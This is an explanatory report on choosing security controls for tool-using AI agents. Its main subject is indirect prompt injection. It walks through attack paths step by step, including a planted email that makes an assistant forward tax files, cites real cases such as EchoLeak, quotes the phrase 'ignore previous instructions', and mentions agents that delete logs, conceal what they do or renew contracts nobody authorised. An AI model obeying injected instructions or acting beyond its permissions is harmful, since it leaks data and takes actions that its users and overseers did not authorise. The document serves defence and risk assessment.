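# Deciding which security controls to require and which to recommend for AI agents that use tools

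## AI agents, prompt injection and what makes a control mandatory

An AI agent is a system in which a language model works towards a goal over several steps, choosing actions and carrying them out through tools. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, such as searching a mailbox, querying a database or sending a message. Organisations use agents to process invoices, answer customers, write software and sort email. Much of that work involves untrusted content, meaning any text, image or tool output that an outsider could have written or altered. An outsider can hide instructions in an email or a web page, and the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection, and it is the characteristic security problem of agents.

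Nobody has a complete fix, so organisations combine controls, which are technical or organisational measures that lower the chance of an attack succeeding or the harm if it does. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published in 2026 by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, contains more than a hundred recommended practices. A security team cannot put them all in place at once, so someone has to decide which controls every agent must have and which ones a team may leave out for a stated reason.

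### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It "never runs anything on its own", according to *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The programmer gives the model a list of tools and describes the inputs each one takes. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, ordinary software carries out the operation and adds the result to the conversation.

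*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) gives a fuller account for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The software first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, tool descriptions and the user's request. It converts the prompt into tokens, which are integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates further tokens from them. The new tokens are either a final answer or a request for a tool call. The software executes any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The cycle repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message for the user. When the user replies, the next prompt also includes the earlier messages and tool calls.

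Before a tool runs, ordinary code receives the model's request and can refuse it. A rule that software applies at this point is an enforced control, which holds whatever the model decides, provided that someone has configured it correctly. Its reach depends on where the tool runs. Programmers run most tools in their own software, but Anthropic runs some, including web search, on its own servers, where the cycle of request and execution can repeat several times before the programmer's application receives a response. Codex has a sandbox (a restricted environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach), but Bolin points out that it covers only the command-line tool that Codex itself supplies. Tools that a user connects from elsewhere must enforce their own limits.

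The other feature that matters for security is that the agent appends whatever a tool returns, including text that a stranger wrote, to the same prompt as the user's request.

### One injected email, step by step

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person typing. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of Kevin Liu, a Stanford student who got Microsoft's Bing Chat to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore the previous ones. Direct injection can do more serious harm when the agent has wider permissions than the person using it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe an agent with write access across company devices. An insider asks it to install a security patch and also clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs.

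In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of sending it to the agent directly. Some writers use "prompt injection" only for this case. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, for example, defines the attack as the work of a third party who is neither the user nor the AI.

A hypothetical case in OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) shows the danger for an agent that handles email. Suppose an assistant has tools to fetch messages, open files and send mail. The attack then runs through the loop like this:

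1. The user asks for a summary of unread email. At this stage the prompt contains only the standing instructions, the tool descriptions and that request.
2. The model outputs a request to fetch the unread messages, and the software fetches them.
3. The messages enter the prompt. One comes from the attacker, and its text tells the assistant to forward the user's tax documents to an outside address.
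4. The model runs again on the longer prompt. If the attack works, it outputs a request to open the tax file, and on the following round a request to send that file to the attacker.
5. The mail software receives a correctly formed request with valid credentials. It sends the file.

The software did what its developers built it to do at each step, with no leaked password and no crash. This route from untrusted content, through the agent, to a harmful action by a particular tool is an attack path. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) breaks such paths into a source, through which the attacker influences the system, and a sink, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the inbox is the source and the send tool is the sink, and the attacker needs both.

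OpenAI has demonstrated attacks of this kind on its own browser agent. In one, which it found with an automated attacker trained for the purpose, a planted email contained instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, it came across the email and sent the resignation letter instead.

Outside researchers reported another prompt injection in 2025 that looks much less like an attack. The email, as OpenAI reproduces it, reads like a colleague's follow-up to a meeting about restructuring. Among some ordinary tasks, it mentions that the reader's assistant has full authorisation to extract an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". It worked 50% of the time in testing. The test used only one email and one user request, which led the agent to the email by telling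 it to read every source about a new-employee process, so the figure doesn't estimate how often injections succeed in general. The example does show that an injection can work without any phrase a filter could look for, such as "ignore previous instructions".

### Why the SQL injection fix does not carry over

Security staff have seen a similar problem with SQL, the language in which programs query databases. Early web applications often built a query by pasting a visitor's input into a command, so a visitor who typed the right punctuation could end the intended command early and add another. Engineers fixed this with prepared statements, also called parameterised queries, which prevent any input from becoming a command. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) explains that the programmer writes the query in advance with placeholders, and the database treats whatever later fills a placeholder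 as separate from the query.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* makes the best-known argument against expecting a version of the placeholder to protect language models. David C, technical director for platforms research at the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the UK government's authority on cyber security, wrote it in December 2025. It argues that comparing the two attacks is dangerous because the SQL fix relies on a separation between instructions and data that language models lack. A database engine executes instructions but only stores or compares data, so engineers can enforce the boundary between them. A language model performs one operation, predicting the next token from all the text so far. If a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV that contains hidden text telling it to approve the candidate, the request and the hidden text arrive in one stream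 and both affect the prediction.

Bolin explains that in the interface Codex uses, each item in a prompt has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. But these roles only influence the model's prediction. Training a model to respect them, or marking outside text as data, makes injection harder, but David C describes such measures as attempts to overlay a distinction between data and instructions on a technology that does not inherently make one.

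David C writes that there is a "good chance" prompt injection will never be properly mitigated in the way SQL injection was, and OpenAI also thinks it unlikely that the problem will ever be fully solved. Neither offers a proof, and some researchers are trying to build the missing boundary between instructions and data into the model itself. Red Hat describes one such technique, ASIDE, in which the application decides which tokens are data and a fixed rotation is applied to their numerical representations, so that the distinction is part of the model's input. ASIDE requires extra training, and Red Hat calls it promising but not yet perfect. The claim that the flaw cannot be patched therefore applies to current models. A team approving an agent this month has to work with those models, though, and should plan for the fact that some injections will succeed.

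### The confused deputy

If prompt injection fits poorly among code injection flaws, it needs a different category. David C proposes the "confused deputy", an older term for a privileged program that someone without those privileges tricks into using them. The email assistant fits this description well because the attacker cannot open the user's files but can get the assistant, which has access, to open them.

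The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a larger case. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent to alter contracts and approve payments. The organisation detects the attack late because a trusted agent performed every action, which makes the audit logs look legitimate.

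Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". Designers should therefore assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker direct control of the agent's tools. The agent's blast radius is the most harm that could result, given its current tools and permissions. If an organisation cannot tolerate the residual risk, which is what remains once the chosen controls are in place, the task may be a bad use for a language model.

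He also passes on a rule of thumb from an exchange between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A stranger who sends an email has no right to open the user's files, so an assistant shouldn't be able to open them while reading that email. This is a demanding form of least privilege, the principle of granting only the access a task needs. It would also prevent the assistant from answering a genuine client who writes to ask for a contract.

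### MUST, SHOULD and the status of a control

People use words like "required" and "recommended" loosely in everyday speech. *Key words for use in RFCs to Indicate Requirement Levels* (Bradner, 1997), also known as RFC 2119, defines them for the internet standards that the Internet Engineering Task Force publishes as RFCs. MUST marks "an absolute requirement". SHOULD, or RECOMMENDED, means that "there may exist valid reasons in particular circumstances to ignore a particular item", but whoever ignores it has to understand and weigh the full implications first. MAY marks an item as optional.

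RFC 8174, *Ambiguity of Uppercase vs Lowercase in RFC 2119 Key Words* (Leiba, 2017), updated RFC 2119 to specify that the key words carry their defined meanings only in capitals. It also says that a text can be binding without using them. Guidance on AI agents shows why readers need such conventions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list "mandatory human approval for decision-making steps" under the heading "Recommended best practices", and their conclusion calls human oversight an essential prerequisite and not an optional safeguard. A team can't tell from this wording whether it may skip the approval step.

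A mandatory control is one that an agent in scope must have to run. A recommended control is one that a team is expected to consider but may leave out for a stated reason. A mandatory control is slightly less strict than Bradner's MUST, because some schemes let a named person grant a recorded exception. It is still stricter than a SHOULD, because the team that builds the agent must persuade someone else to approve the exception, rather than weighing the reasons itself.

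Bradner also advised authors to use the imperatives sparingly, where systems need them to work together or to limit behaviour that could cause harm, and not to use them to impose a particular method unnecessarily. The second point is easy to neglect in security work, for example by requiring every agent to run a certain vendor's injection detector. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security leaders, offers a better model. To address prompt injection, it asks teams to validate that untrusted content cannot authorise sensitive actions, a condition they can test and can meet in several ways.

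### Ranking attacks and ranking controls

Ranking attacks identifies where harm is likely. Whether to require a control or only recommend it is a separate decision, which draws on that ranking but also depends on how well the control works, what it costs and what else it protects against.

An email assistant that can only read the inbox and show its user a plain-text summary is exposed to prompt injection, and so is one that can also open files and send mail to any address. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software risks, ranks prompt injection first among the risks to applications built on language models. At worst, an injection would make the first assistant produce a misleading summary, while it could make the second email an attacker any file the user can open.

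A detector that screens incoming mail for injected instructions seems to be the control that matches the top-ranked attack. It is a probabilistic control, meaning it depends on a model's judgement and so fails some of the time, and OpenAI reports that such screening does not usually catch fully developed attacks like the restructuring email. Another candidate is a rule in the mail software that holds any message to a new outside address until the owner approves it. The rule would be pointless for the summariser, which cannot send anything. For the assistant with the send tool, it would block the theft of the tax documents, as long as the owner checks the message before approving it. A team that treated the ranking as a list of requirements would mandate the detector for both assistants and might never consider the approval rule, which is not specific to prompt injection.

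Approval rules also work when there is no attacker. OpenAI imagines an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it, which would commit the company to a contract nobody authorised. Requiring approval for new commitments would stop the renewal whether the idea came from the agent or from a forged email. A ranking of attacks does not measure a control's total value, which includes every mistake and attack the control stops.

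OpenAI warns that approval before sending does not undo a sensitive read or prevent disclosure by another permitted route. For example, if the second assistant can also open web links, an injected instruction could make it put the tax file's contents into a web address and visit it, and the rule on outgoing mail would not apply.

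## What published rankings and incident records show

Security teams often start with a published list when they rank attacks. For software built on large language models (LLMs), the usual list is OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications. OWASP (2026) released the third edition on 3 August 2026. OWASP ordered earlier editions by practitioners' judgement alone. For the third, it also compared the practitioners' vote with records of actual incidents, which did not support the entry that voters put first.

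### How OWASP ranked the 2026 list

Steve Wilson, a founder of the project, told the software security company ReversingLabs that his colleagues collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and an AI-harm database. They built text classifiers to sort the records into categories, and 6,639 records had enough detail to be sorted. The ranking excludes the other 14% or so.

The vote by hundreds of practitioners made up three quarters of the final weight, and the incident data made up one quarter. The project leads, quoted in Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), defended this split by arguing that "one noisy year of data" should not overturn the judgement of people who do the work. They considered a quarter enough to move an entry where votes and incidents differed sharply. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a summary from a company that sells security testing,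 lists the resulting order alongside the 2025 positions.

| 2026 | Risk | What it covers | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Input changes the model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Confidential data reaches a channel nobody authorised | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The system has more functions, permissions or autonomy than it needs | 6 |
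| 4 | Supply chain | An outside model, dataset or component is unsafe | 3 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | An attacker corrupts what the model learns from or retrieves | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use runs up costs, degrades the service or lets someone copy the model | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | Wrong but credible output influences a person, a workflow or an agent | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Someone extracts instructions or tool descriptions not meant for users | 7, as "system prompt leakage" |
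| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | Flaws affect the similarity search that selects what the model reads | 8 |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software accepts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places, because practitioners had become more worried about attackers running up costs. Improper output handling fell the most, even though OWASP widened the entry to include risks such as programs that automatically fetch links in a model's output. Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, told ReversingLabs that the entry fell because those above it had become more urgent. A lower rank therefore doesn't justify removing a safeguard.

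Both the vote and the incidents supported excessive agency's rise from sixth to third. Jeremy London of Keeper Security, a password-management company, attributes the rise to a change in what organisations deploy. He told ReversingLabs that most applications were chat interfaces or single-step tools when the list began, and that agents had become the norm by 2026. But more agents would produce more incidents even if each agent were no more dangerous than before. To compare risk per agent, OWASP would need to know how many agents were running as well as how many had failed. Its older Top 10 for web applications has a firmer base for this kind of comparison. That list draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications, according to Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for agents.

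Larry Maccherone, founder of the software company Lumenize, doubts that excessive agency deserves its place in the ranking. He argues that an AI system needs considerable freedom to find and repair its own security gaps, so restricting it could leave an organisation less secure. His objection is mainly to restricting agents, while the ranking concerns only the damage they can do. An agent might well need wide permissions to repair itself and still do more damage with them when an attacker takes control.

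### Why the top risk has so few recorded incidents

Prompt injection would not have made the list of ten on incident counts alone. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked high in the incident record but low in the vote.

The published weights do not by themselves explain how injection stayed first. If OWASP had taken a weighted average of the ranks, injection, first in the vote and eleventh at best in the record, would have scored 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5, where a lower score is better. Invicti reports that the vote and the record fully agree on sensitive information disclosure. If both placed it second, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. Either OWASP combined scores instead of ranks, and injection had a large lead among voters, or it adjusted for the reason it gives for injection's low count.

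OWASP calls this reason a "defense effect". Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) quotes the guide's argument that teams fight injection hard, so "fewer clean exploits reach a public database". On this view, the public count understates the risk because organisations are already spending money on defences.

A low count is weak evidence for this, though it could be true. A high count would have confirmed that injection belonged at the top, so if a low count confirms it too, the incident data could not have changed anyone's mind. Companies also spend heavily on preventing leaks of confidential data, yet leaks appear in the record about as often as voters expected, so effort alone does not keep a risk out of the databases.

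DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026), an article from a French-language security site, attributes the defence effect to preventive filters that companies have installed on a large scale. OpenAI, however, has found that filters usually miss fully developed attacks, and Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If he is right, the defence effect would have to come mostly from limits on what an agent can do after an injection succeeds. Those limits would stop many injections from causing harm worth recording.

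At least three other explanations would produce the same low count.

**Under-reporting.** Vulnerability databases list flaws in products. A company whose internal agent forwarded a file to a stranger has little reason to submit an entry, and may not know it happened, because the agent used valid credentials. Wrong answers are easier to notice, which may be part of the reason misinformation ranks so high in the record. Databases of AI harms also have gaps. MIT, which classifies reports from the public AI Incident Database, warns that reporting is voluntary and that some sampling bias is inevitable. The database OWASP used has the same weakness if it also relies on volunteers. Compulsory reporting would help, but *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do* (Constantin, 2026) describes the newest European reporting duty, which took effect on 11 September 2026,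 as "aimed elsewhere".

Disclosure and misinformation may rank high in the incident record because reports often describe the damage more fully than the cause. DCOD reports that the OWASP guide arranges its ten risks in three concentric rings. The outer ring contains entry points (prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning), the middle ring contains amplifiers (excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector weaknesses and improper output handling), and the centre contains impacts (disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation). One attack can pass through all three rings. When an email assistant obeys a planted message and sends tax documents to a stranger, the entry point is injection, the amplifier is excessive agency and the impact is disclosure. If a classifier gives each record a single label and the report mostly describes the damage, the case counts as disclosure. Even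 an accurate classifier cannot recover a cause that the report leaves out. However, excessive agency also ranked high, which fits this explanation less well because it is an amplifier.

Few attackers may be using prompt injection, because criminals may have easier ways in. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) describes a compromise of LiteLLM, a package that connects many agent frameworks to language models. In March 2026, a version with a backdoor stayed on PyPI, the public repository of Python software, for three hours and received nearly 47,000 downloads. An email carrying an injection has to reach a particular agent and suit the tools that agent has. This difference gives attackers a reason to neglect injection, though it doesn't prove that they do.

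These explanations are compatible with one another, and each predicts something that the others do not.

| Explanation | Findings that would support it |
|---|---|
| Defences stop the attacks | Many blocked attempts in the logs of well-defended agents, and more successful attacks on similar agents with weaker defences |
| Victims do not notice or report | Many more cases in companies' private records, or under compulsory reporting, than in public databases |
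| Records describe the damage and omit the cause | A sharp rise in injection's count when reviewers go back over the same incidents and label cause and damage separately |
| Few attackers try | Few attempts on decoy agents that have no defences, and few malicious instructions in samples of web pages and email |

The classification would be the easiest to check, because OWASP already holds the 6,639 records and reviewers could start with a random sample. Testing the effect of defences is harder because companies would have to share their logs of failed attacks. A crawl of public web pages would show how many attackers plant instructions there, but it would miss email and would not show whether any agent followed the instructions.

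Counts also depend on what the compilers accept as an incident. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, emmanuelgjr's public dataset of 7,725 entries, includes software vulnerabilities, attacks that only researchers have demonstrated, and an entry for each type of probe in a popular vulnerability scanner. Injection could look common in such a collection even if it had no victims. The dataset labels entries as real-world cases or research, so a team can separate the two before drawing conclusions.

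Until someone runs these tests, the low count of injections in public databases is not good evidence that an agent is safe without controls. Attacks may be succeeding unnoticed, or defences may be stopping them, in which case only the organisations that installed those defences are protected.

### The separate list for agents

The project leads limit the LLM list to risks that arise when a model is one component of an application. Once the model can call tools, carry memory between sessions and cause effects elsewhere, they place the risk in the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications, published in December 2025. That list covers, for example, an assistant that reads email and sends replies. Respan adds that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two lists and that OWASP advises teams to read both.

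Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, set out the ten entries in their announcement of the list:

1. **Agent goal hijack:** hidden prompts turn the agent to an attacker's purpose.
2. **Tool misuse:** the agent uses a legitimate tool destructively.
3. **Identity and privilege abuse:** leaked credentials let the agent act far beyond its intended scope.
4. **Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities:** an attacker poisons components that the agent loads while running.
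5. **Unexpected code execution:** ordinary language leads the agent to run an attacker's code.
6. **Memory and context poisoning:** planted information changes the agent's behaviour long after the first contact.
7. **Insecure inter-agent communication:** forged messages misdirect groups of agents.
8. **Cascading failures:** a false signal spreads through automated systems and grows more damaging.
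9. **Human-agent trust exploitation:** a polished explanation persuades a person to approve a harmful action.
10. **Rogue agents:** an agent conceals what it does or pursues aims of its own.

According to the announcement, hundreds of people contributed to OWASP's list, reviewers submitted thousands of comments, and an expert review board included members from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Alan Turing Institute and Microsoft. This is good evidence that many specialists recognise the ten categories. It is much weaker evidence for their order, because the announcement mentions no vote, score or incident count that would place tool misuse above memory poisoning, so the numbers are best treated as labels. The announcement names a real case for only six of the entries, and cascading failures and insecure communication between agents are among the four without one.

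Prompt injection has no entry of its own on OWASP's agentic list, although OWASP considers it central to the list. Help Net Security reports that OWASP connects injection with six of the ten categories. A record classified as prompt injection under the LLM list could therefore be classified as goal hijack, tool misuse or memory poisoning under the agentic list, depending on what the agent did next. This makes it more plausible that the count is low because records are classified by outcome. The connections are judgements about how attacks work, so they don't show how many incidents began with an injection.

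### Real cases and what they can establish

Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a 2025 case, as their example of agent goal hijack. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a user's workplace email and documents. Hidden prompts in material that the assistant processed gave attackers a way to extract data silently. EchoLeak shows that an attack path from an inbox to a leak can exist in a major commercial product as well as in a researcher's test system. It also shows why incidents are hard to classify consistently, since one database could list it as an injection and another as a disclosure of sensitive information.

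Several other cases in OWASP's 2026 review of agent security, *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance*, began differently. Help Net Security describes postmark-mcp, a malicious package built on the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Its publisher released fifteen harmless versions to build trust, then added one line of code that sent data out. Anyone who installed it connected their agent to a malicious tool, so the attacker did not need to deceive the model.

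Researchers found a flaw in Cursor, a programming agent, that let an attacker tamper with the environment in which the agent ran its commands. Commands on a pre-approved list would then carry out the attacker's instructions. The list was meant as a safeguard, but it helped the attack because Cursor approved those commands automatically.

LiteLLM, the article's opening case, and postmark-mcp are both compromised software packages, which qualifies its headline claim that injection drives most failures of agents in production. The article bases that claim on a selection of incidents and on OWASP linking injection to six categories, neither of which measures how many failures injection caused.

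Public advisories, in which developers announce security flaws in their products, have a similar limit, because a team cannot conclude that an agent with fewer of them is safer. OWASP tracks 53 agent projects, of which 28 are programming agents. The workflow platform n8n has the most advisories, with 57, followed by Anthropic's Claude Code with 22. A high number might mean that a product has many flaws, that many people examine it, or that its developers are unusually open about what they find.

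Unlike the totals, a single well-documented incident proves that an attack path is possible and shows which permissions it required. A team can then check whether its own agent has the same combination of permissions.

### How a team can use the lists

The lists are most useful for checking whether a team has overlooked a type of attack. For each entry, Respan recommends naming the feature that exposes the application to that risk, such as a memory store or a particular tool. If no feature matches, either the risk does not apply or the team has left something out of its description of the system. This exercise does not depend on the order of the entries, so it works even if the ranking is doubtful.

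Published rankings also give developers, auditors and suppliers a common vocabulary. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that the 2026 edition of the list maps its ten risks to nine other frameworks and classifications, so organisations can connect a finding to rules they already follow. The labels need a year because LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition but means unbounded consumption in the 2026 one. Without the year, someone reading a test report could look up the wrong risk. OWASP is not a regulator and its list is not binding, but auditors and corporate buyers often treat it as a baseline.

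Neither list can rank the attack paths of a particular agent. For example, a support agent might serve several client companies and search all their documents in one shared store. Vector and embedding weaknesses come ninth on the LLM list, but SC Media notes that in shared systems they can let an attacker infer information about other customers' documents, even where login controls are in place. For this agent, that could be the most serious risk. If the agent can also issue refunds, the team cannot tell from prompt injection's first-place ranking whether a forged support ticket or a poisoned web page is the more likely route to the refund tool.

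## Listing and scoring the attack paths of one agent

To rank the risks of its own agent, a team has to start with what the agent can read and do. For example, a customer-support assistant at an online shop reads customers' email and can look up any customer's record, email anyone and refund up to $500, all without asking staff. This example and its figures are invented. The team has to list what the assistant is connected to, trace the routes from a hostile message to a harmful action, and estimate the likely loss from each route.

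### Four lists

OWASP counts the lack of an authoritative inventory as one of the weaknesses behind tool misuse, because an organisation that cannot see all of an agent's tools and permissions cannot assess its exposure. An inventory meant to reveal attack paths needs four lists.

| List | What belongs on it | Entries for the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Anything the agent reads that an outsider could write or alter | Customers' email and attachments; text that customers typed into their own records |
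| Sensitive data | Everything the agent's credentials can open | Every customer's record |
| Tools and permissions | What each tool can read or change, and within what limits | Look up any record; email any address; refund up to $500 |
| Actions without approval | Every action that software carries out before a person has agreed to it | Lookups, emails and refunds |

The list of untrusted content is the easiest to leave incomplete. A customer record looks like internal data, but it may include a delivery note that the customer typed, which can carry an instruction as easily as an email can. OWASP describes attackers who hide instructions in a tool's description, which the model reads but the agent's users never see. Long-term memory belongs on the list too, if outside content can influence what the agent stores. In one of OWASP's scenarios, an attacker spends weeks feeding a marketing agent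 small suggestions about which websites to favour. Each suggestion looks harmless, but the agent eventually publishes a blog post with links to the attacker's sites.

The list of sensitive data should cover everything the agent's credentials can open, even if the task never calls for it. The support assistant normally needs only the record of the customer who wrote in, but it can open every customer's record. OpenAI similarly says that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised there. The team should therefore write down what each tool can do as well as what it is for. It should also check the total loss that each limit allows. A $500 cap on each refund still allows a loss of $5,000 if one message can trigger ten refunds.

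The list of tools should mark any that can make a web request, since a web address can carry data out. Willison (2025) points out in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that this applies even to a tool that only loads an image. A single connector for GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, could read public comments that an attacker had posted, open private code, and propose public changes that exposed that code.

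An approval step removes an action from the fourth list only if software enforces the step. If the only safeguard is a standing instruction for the assistant to check with staff before paying a refund, the refund stays on the list.

### Joining sources to harmful actions

The simplest way to find attack paths is to work backwards from the harm. For each tool, the team asks what an outsider would gain by controlling it, what data the harmful action would need, and what untrusted content could be in the prompt when the model requests that action. The model reads everything in one stream, so content from any source can influence the use of any tool available in the same session unless software keeps them apart.

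The support assistant reads untrusted content in incoming email and in the text that customers typed into their records. An attacker could use either source to make the assistant send someone's record to a stranger, issue a false refund, or send phishing messages from the company's own address. Pairing each source with each harmful action gives six candidate paths. The email paths are more practical because an attacker can send an email at any time, while text in a record has no effect until the assistant happens to open that record.

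Two attack paths that begin with the same kind of email should stay separate if they end in different tools. An email used to steal a record and one used to obtain a refund exploit the same weakness in the model, but they cause different losses, and a team may need different controls to stop them.

A team can examine six paths one by one. An agent with ten sources and twenty harmful actions would have two hundred paths, and a team with several such agents needs a quick way to decide which paths to examine first.

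### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's "lethal trifecta", published in June 2025, is a combination of three capabilities:

- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content, by any mechanism through which text or images under an attacker's control could reach the model;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that an attacker could use to steal the data.

An agent with all three is open to data theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers found attacks of this kind. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by closing the route through which data left, which fits the claim that removing one element breaks the attack. People who assemble agents from separate tools have no vendor to make such fixes, and Willison advises them to avoid combining all three.

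The trifecta does not cover attacks that cause harm without stealing data, as Willison acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* (2025). Without its email tool, the support assistant would no longer meet the definition, but a forged complaint could still get it to issue a refund. OWASP describes a far worse hypothetical case in which the attacker steals nothing. Malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false readings to an agent that runs a water treatment plant, and the agent shuts off a city's water supply.

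Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October of that year, extends the idea to such cases. Until research makes it possible to detect and refuse prompt injection reliably, Meta says, an agent must satisfy no more than two of these properties within a session:

- **[A]** it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- **[B]** it can have access to sensitive systems or private data;
- **[C]** it can change state or communicate externally.

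Meta says an agent should not operate autonomously if it needs all three properties without starting a new session (one where the model starts with a fresh prompt). Meta requires at least supervision for such an agent, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". The support assistant has all three properties every time it opens an email. It would still have them without its email tool, because paying a refund changes state. The water agent also has all three.

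Meta illustrates the choices with an invented assistant called Email-Bot. It could read mail only from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment with no real data, which removes B. Or it could send messages only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft, which Meta counts as removing C. An agent may also change configuration partway through a session. For example, it might browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. Any injected text from the web is still in the prompt at that point, so the switch must also remove the agent's ability to alter those internal systems.

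Meta's post includes a diagram of three overlapping circles, and Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) records that each overlap of two circles is labelled "Safe". Willison welcomed the rule but soon objected, writing on Hacker News as simonw, that untrusted input combined with the ability to change state can do harm even without access to private data or sensitive systems. He added that an exception for this pair would spoil the rule's simplicity.

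The scope of the objection depends on which systems a team counts as sensitive. Suppose a more limited assistant reads complaints and pays refunds but cannot open customer records. If the payment system counts as sensitive, the assistant has all three properties and needs supervision. If it doesn't, the assistant has only A and C, and Meta's diagram labels it safe even though anyone with a persuasive story can get a refund. Meta is more careful in the text, where it promises only to prevent the "highest impact consequences" of injection. A team that adopts the rule should still list the systems it treats as sensitive, including any that move money or delete data.

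The rule is similarly unclear about memory. mbgsec's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), a security blogger's annotated copy of Meta's post, asks whether "change state" includes the agent's own internal state. The answer matters because Meta applies the rule session by session. An agent could read a hostile web page on Monday, save a note about it, and act on the note on Tuesday in a session with no outside content. Treating memory as untrusted content, as in the inventory above, closes this gap.

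Meta also warns that satisfying the rule does not protect against an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a design can satisfy it and still fail because a user approves a warning without reading it. Like the trifecta, the rule only sorts agents into those that pass and those that fail. The support assistant fails because of both the record path and the refund path, so the team still has to decide which to address first.

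### Estimating likelihood, impact and reversibility

The team ranks the paths by expected yearly loss. For each path, it estimates the number of attempts in a year, the share that succeed (the attack success rate), and the harm one success would do, then multiplies the three.

Suppose the support assistant receives 100 hostile messages a year. Of these, 20 are attempts to steal customer records and 80 are attempts to get false refunds, and 5% of each kind succeed. Each theft costs the company $400,000, and each false refund costs $500. These figures are illustrative.

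| Path | Attempts a year | Success rate | Successes a year | Cost of one success | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email to record theft | 20 | 5% | 1 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Email to false refund | 80 | 5% | 4 | $500 | $2,000 |

Record theft has an expected loss 200 times that of false refunds, but a team that ranked its risks by number of incidents would put false refunds first, because they happen four times as often.

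The expected loss is an average over many years, so it is a poor forecast for any single year. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that all 20 attempts on the records fail is 0.95^20, or about 36%. A year without a theft is therefore weak evidence that the estimate was too high. Real attempts are unlikely to be independent, because an attacker who finds wording that works will use it again. If all 80 refund messages succeeded and each could trigger only one refund, the company would lose $40,000, which is 20 times the expected loss from refunds but a tenth of the cost of one theft.

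Reversibility is whether and how quickly the company can undo the harm. The company may be able to recover a false refund, and it can write off $500 if it can't, but nobody can retrieve a customer's record from a stranger's inbox. In this example, ranking by reversibility gives the same order as ranking by expected loss, but the two can conflict. An agent that sends parcels to the wrong address might cost as much in a year as one that occasionally publishes a patient's medical notes. A team would be right to rank the medical notes higher because they can't be made private again.

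It is simpler to record reversibility next to the expected loss, and use it to separate paths whose losses are close, than to multiply the loss by a reversibility score. Multiplying would also count the same harm twice if the $400,000 already includes compensating customers and handling legal claims. The record should also include how soon anyone would notice the harm. OWASP describes an email agent that sends sensitive information to an attacker and then deletes the attacker's message, so a harm that was reversible in principle could go unnoticed until it was too late to reverse.

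### When the guesses are wrong by a factor of ten

In the example, the team knows only the $500 limit for certain, because software enforces it. The other figures are guesses. The team may find some hostile messages in its mail logs but not the ones that nobody recognised, and an attacker who revises a message after each failure may succeed much more often than the team's tests suggest. It is therefore worth changing each guess tenfold to see whether the attack paths stay in the same order.

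| Change to the starting figures | Record theft | False refunds | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $400,000 | $2,000 | Theft, by 200 times |
| Success rate is 0.5% on both paths | $40,000 | $200 | Theft, by 200 times |
| Success rate is 50% on both paths | $4,000,000 | $20,000 | Theft, by 200 times |
| A theft costs $40,000 | $40,000 | $2,000 | Theft, by 20 times |
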